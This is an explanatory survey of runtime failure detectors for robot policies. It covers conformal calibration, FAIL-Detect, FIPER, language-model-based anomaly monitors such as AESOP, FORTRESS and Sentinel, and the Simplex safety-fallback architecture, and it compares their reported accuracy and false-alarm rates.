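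1. An image encoder turns the camera images into a list of numbers. Adding the robot's own state, such as the position of its gripper, gives the observation $O_t$.
2. Before deployment, a network $f_\theta$ learns to transform observations from successful demonstrations into random noise, which consists of numbers scattered around zero in a bell curve.
3. During an attempt, the network estimates the noise that corresponds to the current observation: $Z_t = O_t + f_\theta(O_t, 0)$.
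4. The score is $\lVert Z_t \rVert^2$, the sum of the squares of the numbers in $Z_t$.

$Z_t$ should contain only small numbers when the observation is familiar. The network has not learned the right transformation for unfamiliar observations, so larger numbers tend to remain. If an observation had three numbers instead of the hundreds in a real one, a familiar observation might give (0.5, −1.0, 0.8) and a score of 1.89, and an unfamiliar one might give (3, −4, 2) and a score of 29.

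The score uses only the last two observations, so it is fast to compute and cannot rise merely because an attempt has gone on for a long time. But this also means the monitor can miss a stuck robot, and Xu and colleagues list the lack of a longer memory among the method's limitations.

### Conformal calibration

A score of 29 means little without a threshold. FAIL-Detect and many similar monitors set theirs by conformal calibration, also called conformal prediction, which uses the scores of successful attempts. In the simplest version, the designer runs the policy until it has succeeded $M$ times and notes the highest score in each successful attempt. If $\delta$ is the acceptable share of false alarms, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest of these $M$ scores, where

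$$k = \lceil (M+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 successful attempts and a target of 5%, $k$ is $100 \times 0.95 = 95$, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score.

This works because the highest score from a 100th successful attempt under the same conditions would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100. It would exceed the threshold only if it ranked in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%.

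This argument holds even if the score cannot distinguish successes from failures. If the monitor scored every attempt at random, it would still raise a false alarm on only 5% of successes, but it would also miss 95% of failures. Conformal calibration on successes therefore does not guarantee a limit on how many failures the monitor misses. A bound on misses would require a representative set of failures, which these methods are meant to do without.

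The number of successful attempts also limits which targets are possible. For a target of 5%, the formula gives:

| Successful attempts | $k$ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 95 | Fifth-highest score |
| 50 | 49 | Second-highest score |
| 19 | 19 | Highest score |
| 10 | 11 | None, since there is no 11th score |

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) calibrates each task on 19 successful runs, the smallest number that works, so a single jerky run among them can raise the threshold for all later attempts.

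The 5% is also an average over the calibration sets a designer might collect. With 19 successes, about one set in seven gives a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is above 10%, compared with about one in 40 with 99 successes.

Using the highest score from each attempt matters because a monitor tests the score many times during an attempt. If each of 20 independent tests had a 5% chance of a false alarm, 64% of successful attempts would trigger at least one. Successive scores are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 5%.

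A single threshold for the whole attempt has a drawback, though. Passing a hammer from one robot arm to the other may normally produce higher scores than waiting, and a threshold high enough for the handover could hide a problem during the wait. FAIL-Detect therefore uses a threshold that changes over time:

$$\eta_t = \mu_t + h_t$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average score of successful attempts at time $t$. The margin $h_t$ comes from a separate group of successful attempts and depends on how far each one's score strayed from the average at its furthest point, so the bound still covers the whole attempt.

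*Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses a similar band but lacks the exact guarantee because it leaves out the small correction that turns $M$ into $M+1$. It describes its error level as approximate. The difference is usually modest. With 50 successes and a single threshold, leaving out the correction could mean using the 48th score instead of the 49th, which raises the expected false alarm rate from 3.9% to 5.9%.

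The more serious condition is that new successes must resemble the old ones. According to *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), the guarantee does not strictly hold for working robots, because their readings are correlated over time and because worn parts, drifting sensors and different operators change what a normal attempt looks like.

### How FAIL-Detect performed

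Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks, such as putting a square nut on a peg, and on a physical two-armed robot that folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. They also changed the conditions. In simulation, they raised a camera 10 cm partway through the attempt. In the physical tests, they crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it, or gave the robot a green towel for the spill when it had trained only with white and grey ones.

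They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes without an alarm. A monitor that never raises an alarm gets 50%. The best balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the physical robot. These figures somewhat overstate what a user could expect, because they use the best score in each case, whereas a user has to choose one in advance. The new score, logpZO, was among the best three in 11 of 16 comparisons in simulation. It took about 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC, the part of an earlier monitor called Sentinel that checks whether successive action predictions agree.

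The alarms often came at moments a person would also pick out, such as when the nut slipped from the gripper. Nobody had described a slipping nut to the detector, which supports the idea that a description of success can reveal specific failures.

The changed conditions caused more trouble on the physical robot. When Xu and colleagues calibrated the detectors only on successes from the original setting, some raised an alarm on nearly every successful attempt in the new one. Calibrating on successes from the new setting helped, but a household robot would then need new successes whenever conditions changed, such as when its owner bought different towels.

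Xu and colleagues suggest that some of these alarms may be justified, because even the successful attempts in the new settings were often slow or jerky and perhaps should count as failures. That may be right for a robot that handles glass. But if the owner only wanted a clean table and got one, counting the attempt as a failure replaces the owner's standard with the detector's.

### Unusual and failed attempts

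The main objection to this whole approach is that an unusual attempt can succeed and a failed one can look normal. There are four possible cases, shown here for a drone whose monitor has learned from recorded deliveries:

| Case | Example | Monitor's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual success | The drone delivers the box on the first snowy day | Alarm | False alarm |
| Unusual failure | The box hangs by one corner and then falls | Alarm | Failure caught |
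| Ordinary-looking failure | The drone leaves the box at an identical house next door | No alarm | Miss |
| Ordinary success | The drone makes a routine delivery | No alarm | Correct |

The conformal guarantee covers only the ordinary successes. It does not apply to the snowy day, because the calibration flights did not include snow.

Unusual successes become a bigger problem as policies improve. Suppose a detector raises an alarm whenever it encounters an unfamiliar towel. If the policy fails with half of these towels, half of the alarms are false. If a better policy fails with only a tenth of them, nine out of ten alarms are false, even though the detector has not changed. The designer can recalibrate the detector, but only after collecting successful runs with the unfamiliar towels.

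Failures that look normal are harder to fix. If a delivery to the wrong house gets the same score as a correct one, lowering the threshold does not help. The monitor needs different information, such as the house number, and somebody has to realise this. The objection that hand-written conditions cover only what somebody thought to measure therefore also applies to learned monitors, though less strongly. A camera records many things that nobody specifically chose to measure, so a learned monitor can react to a crushed box without a damage sensor.

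### FIPER: two warning signs

The strange towel matters only if the policy cannot handle it, and the policy's own actions may indicate whether it can. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025), from the Technical University of Munich, uses this idea in a monitor called FIPER, which raises an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the policy is also uncertain about what to do.

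FIPER measures unfamiliarity with two networks. One of them, $g$, has random weights that never change, so it turns each observation into an arbitrary list of numbers. The other, $f_\theta$, learns to reproduce those numbers for observations from successful attempts. The score is the distance between their outputs:

$$s_{\text{obs}}(O_t) = \lVert f_\theta(O_t) - g(O_t) \rVert$$

The outputs nearly match on familiar observations. The distance is usually larger on unfamiliar ones, because $f_\theta$ was not trained on them. Both networks receive the output of the policy's image encoder instead of the raw images. Römer and colleagues expect this to filter out visual details that don't affect the policy.

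These policies are partly random, so the same observation may lead to different sequences of movements. FIPER measures uncertainty by drawing between 30 and 256 sequences at each step and checking how much they differ.

Measuring the average distance between them would be misleading. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, half of the sequences may go each way. They end up far apart, yet each is a perfectly good plan. FIPER instead divides the space around the gripper into small cells and counts how many sequences put the gripper in each cell at a given future step. If $p_c$ is the share in cell $c$, the entropy is

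$$E = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c.$$

For 32 sampled sequences, it takes values such as these:

| Where the 32 sequences put the gripper | Entropy |
|---|---|
| All in one cell | 0 |
| 16 in a cell on the left, 16 in a cell on the right | 1 |
| 4 in each of eight cells | 3 |
| Each in a different cell | 5 |

A clear choice between left and right has low entropy even if the two cells are a metre apart. FIPER adds up the entropies of all the steps in the planned sequence.

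A policy can often recover from one strange image or a moment of uncertainty, so FIPER sums each score over a recent window before applying the threshold. Römer and colleagues also tried summing the scores over the whole attempt so far, which could increase accuracy but made the alarms much later, mainly because the total distinguished failed attempts by their greater length.

### What FIPER caught

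The tests covered three simulated tasks and two physical ones. To provoke failures, the researchers varied conditions such as the size of the blocks and the starting position of the chair. In the rope task, the robot had to form a pretzel, and the researchers sometimes twisted the rope about its own axis. The twist is not visible in the first camera image and appears only when the robot puts down one end of the rope and the rope springs back.

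| Task | Attempts in the test | Failures caught | Successes with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 400 | 75% | 43% |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 800 | 84% | 38% |
| Pushing a T-shaped object into place (simulated) | 300 | 98% | 56% |
| Forming a rope into a pretzel (physical) | 20 | 100% | 30% |
| Pushing a chair under a table (physical) | 20 | 100% | 7% |
| Average over the tasks | | 92% | 35% |

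FIPER had the highest balanced accuracy in the comparison, at 78%, ahead of 69% for logpZO and 68% for STAC. It caught 92% of failures, while logpZO caught 55%, but it also raised false alarms on 35% of successes, compared with 16% for logpZO. For each method, Römer and colleagues used the window length and threshold type that performed best across these same tasks, so results would probably be somewhat worse if the settings had to be chosen beforehand.

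False alarms were also far more frequent than the calibration targets of 1% to 10%. There are several likely reasons. Many test attempts took place in changed settings, which the guarantee doesn't cover. FIPER's best results came from a threshold that treats each moment separately, so small chances of a false alarm can add up over an attempt. The same successful attempts were used to train the observation score and set its threshold, although the proof requires separate sets. For the two physical tasks, there were only ten such attempts, too few to guarantee a 5% rate even with the simplest method.

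Römer and colleagues have better evidence for their claim that the scores distinguish failed attempts from unusual ones. They grouped the attempts by outcome and by whether anyone had changed the setting. On average, both scores were higher for failures in the original setting than for successes in a changed one, as we would expect if the scores track failure and not just novelty.

This comparison does not quite match the four cases above, because a failed attempt that starts in the original setting can still become unusual, for example when the robot drops a block. Average scores also don't show how much the individual scores overlap. PCA-kmeans, an older detector that measures the distance to the nearest cluster of familiar observations, also had different average scores for successes and failures, but it raised an alarm on 76% of the successes.

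### Requiring both signs or either one

Römer and colleagues tested a version of FIPER that raises an alarm when either score exceeds its threshold, instead of only when both do. They compared a constant threshold, a threshold band like FAIL-Detect's, and the threshold that treats each moment separately. The alarm times are averages over the failures caught, as a share of the longest time allowed.

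| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes with a false alarm | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Both scores are high | Band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both scores are high | Separate for each moment | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either score is high | Constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either score is high | Band | 98% | 82% | 8% |
| Either score is high | Separate for each moment | 100% | 95% | 2% |

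Requiring both signs greatly reduced false alarms. This rule can't catch more failures than either score alone at the same thresholds, because it only removes alarms. With a constant threshold, it missed 41% of failures, while the "either" version, which needs only one sign, missed 7%. FIPER catches most failures only because it combines the two-sign rule with the most sensitive threshold. That threshold makes the "either" version useless, because it raises an alarm almost immediately on nearly every attempt.

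The observation score performs poorly alone. In FIPER's own tests, it gave false alarms on 55% of successful runs. A later evaluation, *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), found a rate of about 60% on physical robots, using a threshold calibrated for roughly 10%. The action score alone did better, catching 92% of failures with false alarms on 44% of successful runs. Adding the observation score removed about a fifth of those false alarms without reducing the share of failures caught. This supports combining the two scores, although most of the false alarms remained.

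The combination is most likely to miss confident mistakes. Suppose a policy has learned to pick up brown boxes and now faces a brown suitcase. The image is unfamiliar, but if every sampled action sequence reaches for the suitcase, the entropy is low and FIPER raises no alarm. The combination can also miss real uncertainty when a policy has learned from very varied demonstrations, because the policy's actions may be scattered even when it succeeds, which raises the threshold.

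Timing can cause errors too. If a robot drops an object and picks it up on the second try, the rest of the task runs later than in the calibration attempts, and a threshold that changes over time may flag the successful recovery as a failure. Römer and colleagues recommend a constant threshold when timing varies this much. They also suggest the "either" version where a failure could injure somebody or break expensive equipment, and warn that FIPER's accuracy may still be too low for an assembly line.

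Another way to deal with unusual successes is to examine each anomaly before raising an alarm. The detector in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) also learns only from successful demonstrations. When its score exceeds the threshold, a vision-language model checks what has changed and discards the anomaly if it seems harmless. This could prevent an alarm about a green towel or the first snow. The filter could not catch the box at the wrong house, because it only examines anomalies the detector has already found.

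## Asking a general-purpose model to judge

A detector trained on recordings of good deliveries can miss the mistake when a drone leaves a box at an identical house next door. A neighbour who read the label would notice it without having seen any of the drone's earlier flights. Large language models and vision-language models may be able to do the same, because their training data covers addresses, parcels, wet floors, hot stoves and most other things a robot is likely to encounter.

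The proposal is to describe the task to a general-purpose model, show it the scene and ask whether something has gone wrong. Nobody has to write failure conditions in advance or collect examples of failure. The model could also take context into account, so that it raises an alarm about a knife in a cot but not one in a kitchen drawer.

### Semantic anomalies

This approach is best suited to scenes in which every part of the system works but the situation is misleading. Tesla's driver-assistance system has disengaged because of a truck carrying traffic lights that were switched off, and other cars have braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. The cameras worked, and the software correctly recognized a traffic light or a stop sign, which cars should normally obey. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) calls such a scene a semantic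 anomaly, meaning an unusual combination of familiar things that misleads the system as a whole.

An engineer could write a condition about traffic lights on trucks, but a thousand kinds of object form almost 500,000 pairs, most of them harmless.

Elhafsi and colleagues built a monitor that checks two camera images per second:

1. An object detector turns the image into a list of phrases, such as "a traffic light on a truck".
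2. A program puts the list into a prompt, which asks for anything that could make the car act unsafely or break traffic rules. The prompt includes a worked example about a pedestrian with a bright green balloon, which the car might mistake for a green light.
3. A language model answers four questions about each object, such as whether it is common on the road and whether the car can drive safely near it.
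4. The model then classifies the whole scene as normal or anomalous.

In a driving simulator, the monitor caught 92% of 50 anomalies, which included billboards, trucks with traffic lights, and strange objects such as an elephant in the next lane. Two conventional detectors caught 30% and 48%. One measured how uncertain the car's object detector was, and the other how unusual the image looked. Both can miss a picture of a stop sign, because it is easy to recognize and looks ordinary.

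However, the language model raised false alarms on 22% of normal observations. Many of these came from the first step, when the object detector described real stop signs as pictures on billboards. With perfect descriptions, the monitor caught every anomaly and the false-alarm rate fell to 8%. At two observations per second, even 8% means a false alarm about every six seconds on average. Detection was also scored more leniently than false alarms, because the monitor had to flag an anomaly only once while it was visible.

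The language model was a poor replacement for conventional detectors at the task they were designed for. When the car's object detector made mistakes in ordinary scenes, the language model caught 9% of them and the uncertainty-based detector caught 80%. Both raised false alarms more than 40% of the time. A list of objects doesn't show that one of them is wrong if the combination is plausible.

### Strange scenes and actual failures

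A strange scene matters only if it makes the system fail. Elhafsi and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm that used a learned policy to put coloured blocks into bowls. They added one more object to the table. In half of the attempts, the object resembled a block or a bowl, for example a spatula with a square purple head beside purple blocks.

The language model's judgements were close to a person's. It flagged 86% of the look-alikes and only 16% of the other objects. The alarms were nevertheless useless for predicting whether the robot would fail:

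| Additional object | Failures with an alarm | Successes with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Resembled a block or bowl | 113 of 136 (83%) | 103 of 114 (90%) |
| Did not resemble one | 17 of 114 (15%) | 22 of 136 (16%) |
| All attempts | 130 of 250 (52%) | 125 of 250 (50%) |

Elhafsi and colleagues attribute this to the policy's erratic behaviour. It failed in about 30% of attempts even without an additional object, and it sometimes kept reaching for an empty part of the table. The prompt described the scene and the task but contained no record of where this particular policy tended to fail, which the model could not infer from common sense about purple spatulas.

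This weakens the case for asking a general-purpose model to predict failures from the scene alone. The case is stronger when the hazard does not depend on the policy's quirks, as with a landing site on fire, or when the failure is already visible.

### A fast detector backed by a slower model

Many robots cannot wait for a large model to answer. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 took roughly 19 seconds to reply when it was queried from a drone's computer and asked to write out its reasoning. A drone flying at 2.5 m/s covers about 47 m in that time. The paper's system, AESOP, therefore runs a fast detector continuously and consults a large model only when the detector finds something unusual.

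The fast detector compares meanings. A small language model turns a description of the scene into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Let $e_t$ be the embedding of the current scene and $e_1, \dots, e_N$ the embeddings of scenes that the robot has handled safely. The simplest version of the score is

$$s(e_t) = -\max_i \frac{e_i \cdot e_t}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e_t\rVert}.$$

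The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The score is therefore high when even the most similar earlier scene is quite different. AESOP sets the threshold so that about 95% of the safe scenes fall below it.

When the detector's score exceeds the threshold, a large language model decides whether the robot should continue or switch to one of several prepared responses. In a test with a real drone, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground triggered the detector, and the language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, correctly decided that the drone could land as planned. When another drone was occupying the landing spot, the model chose an alternative.

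While the drone waits for the language model's answer, it follows a path that keeps every prepared response possible, usually by slowing down. In 500 simulated scenarios, it always reached the place the model chose. A planner that ignored the delay did so in only 23% of them, and one that began looking for an escape after detecting the danger did so in 15%. These figures measure only whether the drone reached the chosen place, which could still be the wrong one.

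The simulation assumed a reply within 1.5 seconds. On the drone's computer, replies with written-out reasoning took an average of 3.1 seconds with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 18.9 seconds with GPT-4. GPT-4 was more accurate in a test about air taxis, in which the models had to decide whether an anomaly was dangerous. It recognized 89% of the dangerous anomalies and raised false alarms on 10% of the harmless ones, compared with 82% and 28% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A designer who chooses the more accurate model therefore has to keep the robot's options open for longer while it waits for a reply.

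The small models did surprisingly well at finding anomalies. On the simulated driving scenes, the best text embeddings caught 95% of the anomalies with a 5% false-alarm rate, while GPT-4, when it answered directly, caught 74% with a 19% false-alarm rate. The comparison favoured the embeddings, because they used perfect descriptions of the objects, while GPT-4 relied on an object detector's descriptions. The embeddings also benefited from AESOP's record of what this car normally encounters, which general knowledge cannot provide.

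That record has to be representative. Sinha and colleagues also tried embeddings of the camera images, which remove the need for an object detector. The false-alarm rate was 5% when the record included the test routes and 57% when it did not, because the anomaly detector flagged ordinary streets that were unfamiliar. The larger model also misses any anomaly that the detector classifies as normal, because the system queries it only about scenes the detector flags.

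### Letting the model write the conditions

Another way to avoid the delay is to ask the large model before anything goes wrong. Code-as-Monitor, a system from 2025, has a vision-language model write monitoring conditions as code, which an ordinary computer runs while the robot works. For a robot that carries a tray of glasses, the code might calculate the tray's tilt from the camera image and raise an alarm if it exceeds 10 degrees. The check takes very little time, and the rule is as readable as a hand-written one.

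Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, use a less exact kind of condition in their system FORTRESS. Before or during normal operation, a large model receives a description of the surroundings, often with an image, and lists general hazards such as "near human" or "high temperature". A smaller model then turns each hazard $\phi$ into an embedding $e_\phi$. The distance between a scene with embedding $e$ and the hazard is

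$$d(e, e_\phi) = 1 - \frac{e \cdot e_\phi}{\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert e_\phi\rVert},$$

and the scene counts as hazardous if

$$d(e, e_\phi) < \Delta_\phi.$$

The system sets the threshold $\Delta_\phi$ using descriptions of safe scenes. With 100 descriptions and a tolerance of 5%, it chooses the largest threshold that classifies at least 95 of them as safe. A legged robot on a building site could then treat a ladder as harmless but keep away from a person on a ladder, even though it had no recordings of accidents.

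Listing the hazards took between 3.7 and 15.7 seconds on average, depending on the model, but checking a scene against the finished list took 0.011 seconds. Planning a safe route took another 1.3 seconds. The table compares the balanced accuracy of two methods for telling unsafe scenes from safe ones: using the short list of hazards and asking a large model about every scene.

| Method | Boat (invented scenes) | Car (invented scenes) | Legged robot (real scenes) |
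|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard list, Voyage AI embeddings | 97% | 89% | 73% |
| Hazard list, OpenAI embeddings | 81% | 90% | 66% |
| Hazard list, Qwen2 embeddings | 72% | 78% | 90% |
| Asking o3-mini | 83% | 83% | 87% |
| Asking o4-mini | 76% | 86% | 85% |
| Asking GPT-4o | 76% | 61% | 64% |

The best hazard list beat the large models in every column, but a different embedding model produced it each time. On the real scenes, two of the three lists did worse than o3-mini and o4-mini. So a designer would have to test several embedding models on labelled scenes from the site before choosing one. People wrote the hazard lists for the boat and the car, so only the last column tests a list that a model produced from the robot's surroundings.

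Errors in model-written conditions are easiest to find when they cause false alarms. An engineer can run the code for the tray on recordings of successful trips. If the 10-degree limit raises an alarm whenever the robot turns a corner, the limit is too strict. FORTRESS does part of this automatically when it sets its thresholds. The conditions also need to be tested together, because their false alarms can add up.

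A missing condition causes no false alarms, so recordings of success cannot reveal it. If the model omits the risk of glasses sliding off a level tray when the robot brakes, the code will still pass every test on successful trips. Engineers need recorded or staged failures to find the omission. Ganai and colleagues asked for lists of up to 50 hazards and tested them on descriptions of unsafe scenes. Accuracy generally improved as the lists grew, then levelled off. This suggests that a model can cover many dangers with a few dozen general phrases, at least when the test contains the kinds of danger that people and language models readily come up with.

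Like a hand-written list, this one still gives no protection against dangers it omits. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), FORTRESS classifies a new fallback as safe if it is not close to a known failure state. It would therefore classify a dangerous fallback as safe if the danger resembled nothing on the list.

Reducing a scene to code or phrases also discards information. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* that such systems can lose the small visual details that distinguish a subtle failure from a success. For example, a check on the tilt of the tray would miss a crack in one of the glasses.

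### Sentinel

Sentinel monitors the policy's behaviour as well as the scene. Agia divides the failures of learned policies into two categories. In an erratic failure, the policy keeps changing its plan, as when a robot switches between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right and then hits it. In a failure to progress, the policy behaves consistently but does not complete the task, because it stalls, drifts away or puts an object in the wrong place. A fast monitor handles erratic failures, since an erratic robot may break something within seconds, and a slow vision-language model handles failures to progress because a stalled robot can usually wait.

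The fast monitor, STAC, uses the fact that many policies plan further ahead than they act. Suppose a policy predicts the next 16 movements, and the robot carries out 8 before the policy predicts again. The last 8 movements of the old prediction then cover the same period as the first 8 of the new one. If the policy is following a steady plan, the two predictions should agree.

A single pair of predictions can differ by chance, because these policies are partly random. STAC therefore samples many predictions each time and measures the statistical distance $\hat{D}$ between the old set and the new one, for the overlapping period only. If the robot carries out $k$ movements between predictions, the score after $j$ rounds is

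$$\eta_{jk} = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \hat{D}\bigl(\bar{\pi}_{ik}, \tilde{\pi}_{(i+1)k}\bigr),$$

where $\bar{\pi}_{ik}$ is the old set of predictions for the overlap and $\tilde{\pi}_{(i+1)k}$ is the new one. STAC raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold, which conformal calibration sets from the total scores of successful attempts.

Suppose the distance in a normal attempt is about 0.1 per round and the threshold is 3. A policy whose predictions change a lot from round to round, with a distance of 0.5, triggers an alarm in the seventh round. A stalled robot that repeats almost the same prediction, with a distance of 0.02, would take more than 150 rounds to trigger one.

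Adding up the distances lets STAC detect a slight jitter that lasts for the whole attempt. But an attempt with a normal distance of 0.1 in each round also triggers an alarm in the 31st round. Some of STAC's alarms may therefore mean only that an attempt has taken unusually long, as with FIPER's scores when Römer and colleagues added them up over a whole attempt.

To detect failures to progress, Sentinel gives a vision-language model a description of the task, a series of images from the attempt so far, the elapsed time and the time limit. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with "ok" or "failure". The series of images is essential. When GPT-4o received only one image from a task in which two robots close a box, it classified every attempt as a failure, even the successful ones.

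Sentinel raises an alarm if either monitor does. The first three rows of the table are for the simulated box task with mostly erratic failures. The other rows are for a physical robot that pushes a chair under a table, with ten successful and ten failed attempts.

| Task | Monitor | Failures caught | Successes with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box | STAC | 99% | 6% |
| Closing a box | GPT-4o | 77% | 9% |
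| Closing a box | Both (Sentinel) | 100% | 13% |
| Pushing a chair | STAC | 80% | 10% |
| Pushing a chair | GPT-4o | 90% | 0% |
| Pushing a chair | Both (Sentinel) | 100% | 10% |

On the box task, STAC and GPT-4o together caught the last 1% of failures that STAC alone had missed, but false alarms doubled and the share of attempts classified correctly fell from 96% to 91%. The combination, Sentinel, was much more useful in tests where the policies mostly failed to progress. It caught 93% of those failures, compared with 44% for STAC alone, with a 7% increase in the false-alarm rate. STAC alone would be better for a designer who expects only erratic failures, but few designers can be sure that their system won't fail in other ways.

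GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer. Agia considers this acceptable because a stalled robot rarely needs immediate attention. The argument is weaker for other failures to progress, such as a robot steadily carrying a pan of hot oil to the wrong place.

The researchers tested Sentinel on four simulated and physical tasks, changing the size, shape or position of the objects. Sentinel detected over 97% of what Agia calls unknown failures, unknown because the researchers had set up the monitor with only successful attempts and a description of the task.

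Agia acknowledges that the two categories may not cover every failure. If a robot closes the box smoothly and on time but crushes something inside, the failure fits neither category. Like other monitors calibrated only on successful attempts, Sentinel has no formal guarantee about missed failures. STAC's guarantee on false alarms does not cover the vision-language model, and combining the two can add up their false alarms. Sentinel is also designed to detect failures as they happen, not to predict them.

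### Training the model on failures

The large models in these tests were not trained specifically on robot failures, so such training might make their verdicts more accurate. One earlier system, AHA, learned from simulated failures with written explanations. According to Qi and colleagues, it did not generalize beyond the kinds of failure in its training data. Their own system, ARMOR, learns from a large collection of recordings labeled only "success" or "failure" and a much smaller collection that also has human explanations. A robot's logs can often supply the success and failure labels automatically.

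ARMOR has one output for the verdict and another for the explanation. In each round, the model receives the video together with its previous verdict and explanation, and produces new ones. During part of the training, it starts from its own earlier answers, so that it learns to correct the mistakes it actually makes. When the system is in use, it runs this process several times in parallel and selects the answer with the lowest value of

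$$C = H_{\text{verdict}} + \lambda H_{\text{explanation}}.$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which FIPER uses to measure the scatter of planned movements, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the explanation. Low entropy means the model assigns most of the probability to one answer.

Qi and colleagues report that ARMOR improved failure detection by up to 30% over earlier approaches, and the quality of explanations, as scored by another language model, by up to 100%. These figures are from the most favourable comparisons and do not separate missed failures from false alarms, but they support the claim that untrained models leave considerable room for improvement.

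ARMOR can still select a confident error. Suppose one run is 99% sure of the wrong verdict and another is 60% sure of the right one. Their entropies are about 0.08 and 0.97 bits, so if the explanations are equally certain, the system selects the wrong verdict. Selecting by confidence helps only if the model is more often right when it is confident. The repeated rounds also take longer than a single answer.

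Training also means that somebody has to collect labelled failures, and avoiding that was part of the appeal of using a general-purpose model. Labels take much less work to produce than written explanations, but the robot still has to fail while somebody records it.

### How the question is put

A general-purpose model's verdict can depend on details of the prompt that should make no difference. Elhafsi and colleagues found that changing the order of the objects listed in the prompt reversed two of their driving monitor's mistakes, a false alarm about "a building by the road" and a failure to flag a stop sign on a billboard. The monitor also tended to copy the reasoning in the worked examples. Without examples, its answers were more original but less relevant to the task.

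Some changes to the prompt help. In the air taxi test, Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-4 recognized 65% of the dangerous anomalies when it answered directly and 89% when it first considered each object in writing, while false alarms rose from 6% to 10%. A monitor could also ask the same question several times with the objects in a different order and treat disagreement between the answers as a warning. Both remedies take more computation, and the first takes more time. All these figures come from models released between 2022 and 2025. Newer models may be less sensitive to such changes, but a designer would have to test each model and prompt.

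A better model cannot recover information that the prompt leaves out, just as Peters and Parnas's monitor could not tell apart pen positions that gave the same tablet reading. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, proves a similar limit for monitors of software agents. If the object detector outputs "traffic light" both for a working light and for one on a truck, the language model has to give the same answer to both or guess. Showing the model the image instead of a list of detected objects avoids this loss, but the model still lacks any information outside the picture.

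Even with complete information, the model needs some standard of failure. Elhafsi and colleagues asked for anything that might make the car act unsafely, and left the model to decide what was unsafe. Unlike a network trained on normal flights, the model gives reasons, so a reader can spot a poor one. In the false alarm about the building, the reason given was that the building could block the car's view of the road. But the model accepted similar buildings in other scenes, so the explanation does not reveal a rule that the monitor consistently applies.

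The lack of a standard matters most for tasks like tidying a room with a half-finished jigsaw on the floor. A vision-language model will judge whether the room is tidy, probably by what people usually mean by the word, although the residents disagree. They can settle the matter by adding "leave unfinished puzzles where they are" to the prompt. That sentence is a monitoring condition written by hand in English instead of temporal logic, and the model may not apply it consistently.

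## Monitoring a few safety limits and keeping a safe fallback

The residents who disagree about the jigsaw would all agree that the robot must not run into a child. A monitor can watch only the few limits that the robot must never cross and ignore whether the room is tidy. When the robot gets close to one of these limits, the monitor hands control to a safe fallback, such as braking to a stop. Supporters of this approach think the aim should be to keep the robot from doing harm, not to detect every failure, and they accept that it will sometimes do its job badly.

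Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, describes a hospital pump that lets patients give themselves morphine after surgery by pressing a button. Engineers can't verify a patient the way they verify software, but the pump must be safe even if the patient presses the button too often. A limit on the dose prevents an overdose whatever the patient does, so the pump doesn't have to check whether each press is sensible. The limit may leave a patient in pain, which is a failure of the pump's task but not a deadly one.

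### The Simplex architecture

Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, applies the same idea to software in the Simplex architecture. Suppose a trained network flies the delivery drone between buildings. The network is the complex controller, which performs well but is too complicated to verify. The simple controller can only brake and hover, so engineers can check it thoroughly. A switch chooses between them:

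1. The network proposes a command, such as flying forward faster.
2. The switch predicts where the drone would be after that command and how fast it would be moving.
3. If the simple controller could still stop the drone safely from there, the drone carries out the command.
4. Otherwise, the switch rejects the command and the simple controller takes over.

Let $S$ be the set of states in which the drone respects its limits, and let $R$ be the set of states from which the simple controller can keep it in $S$ from then on. If the drone is in state $x$ and the network proposes command $u$, the switch predicts the next state $f(x,u)$ and accepts the command only if

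$$f(x,u) \in R.$$

A drone flying at 10 m/s towards a wall 1 m away is still in $S$, because it hasn't hit anything, but it is no longer in $R$. If the simple controller took over only when the drone left $S$, it would be too late to prevent the crash.

If the drone starts in $R$, every accepted command leaves it in $R$. After a rejected command, the simple controller takes over from a state in $R$, so the drone never crosses a limit. This argument holds even for a badly trained network, because it does not depend on how the network chooses its commands. But it relies on the prediction being correct, so the designer has to allow for gusts and sensor errors when working out $R$.

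The switch tests whether the aircraft would remain recoverable, not whether a command is correct, which may be impossible to determine in flight. Sha contrasts this with sorting a list, where a program can test the answer. A fast but unverified program sorts the list while a verified component prevents it from adding, changing or deleting items. If the result is out of order or late, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead.

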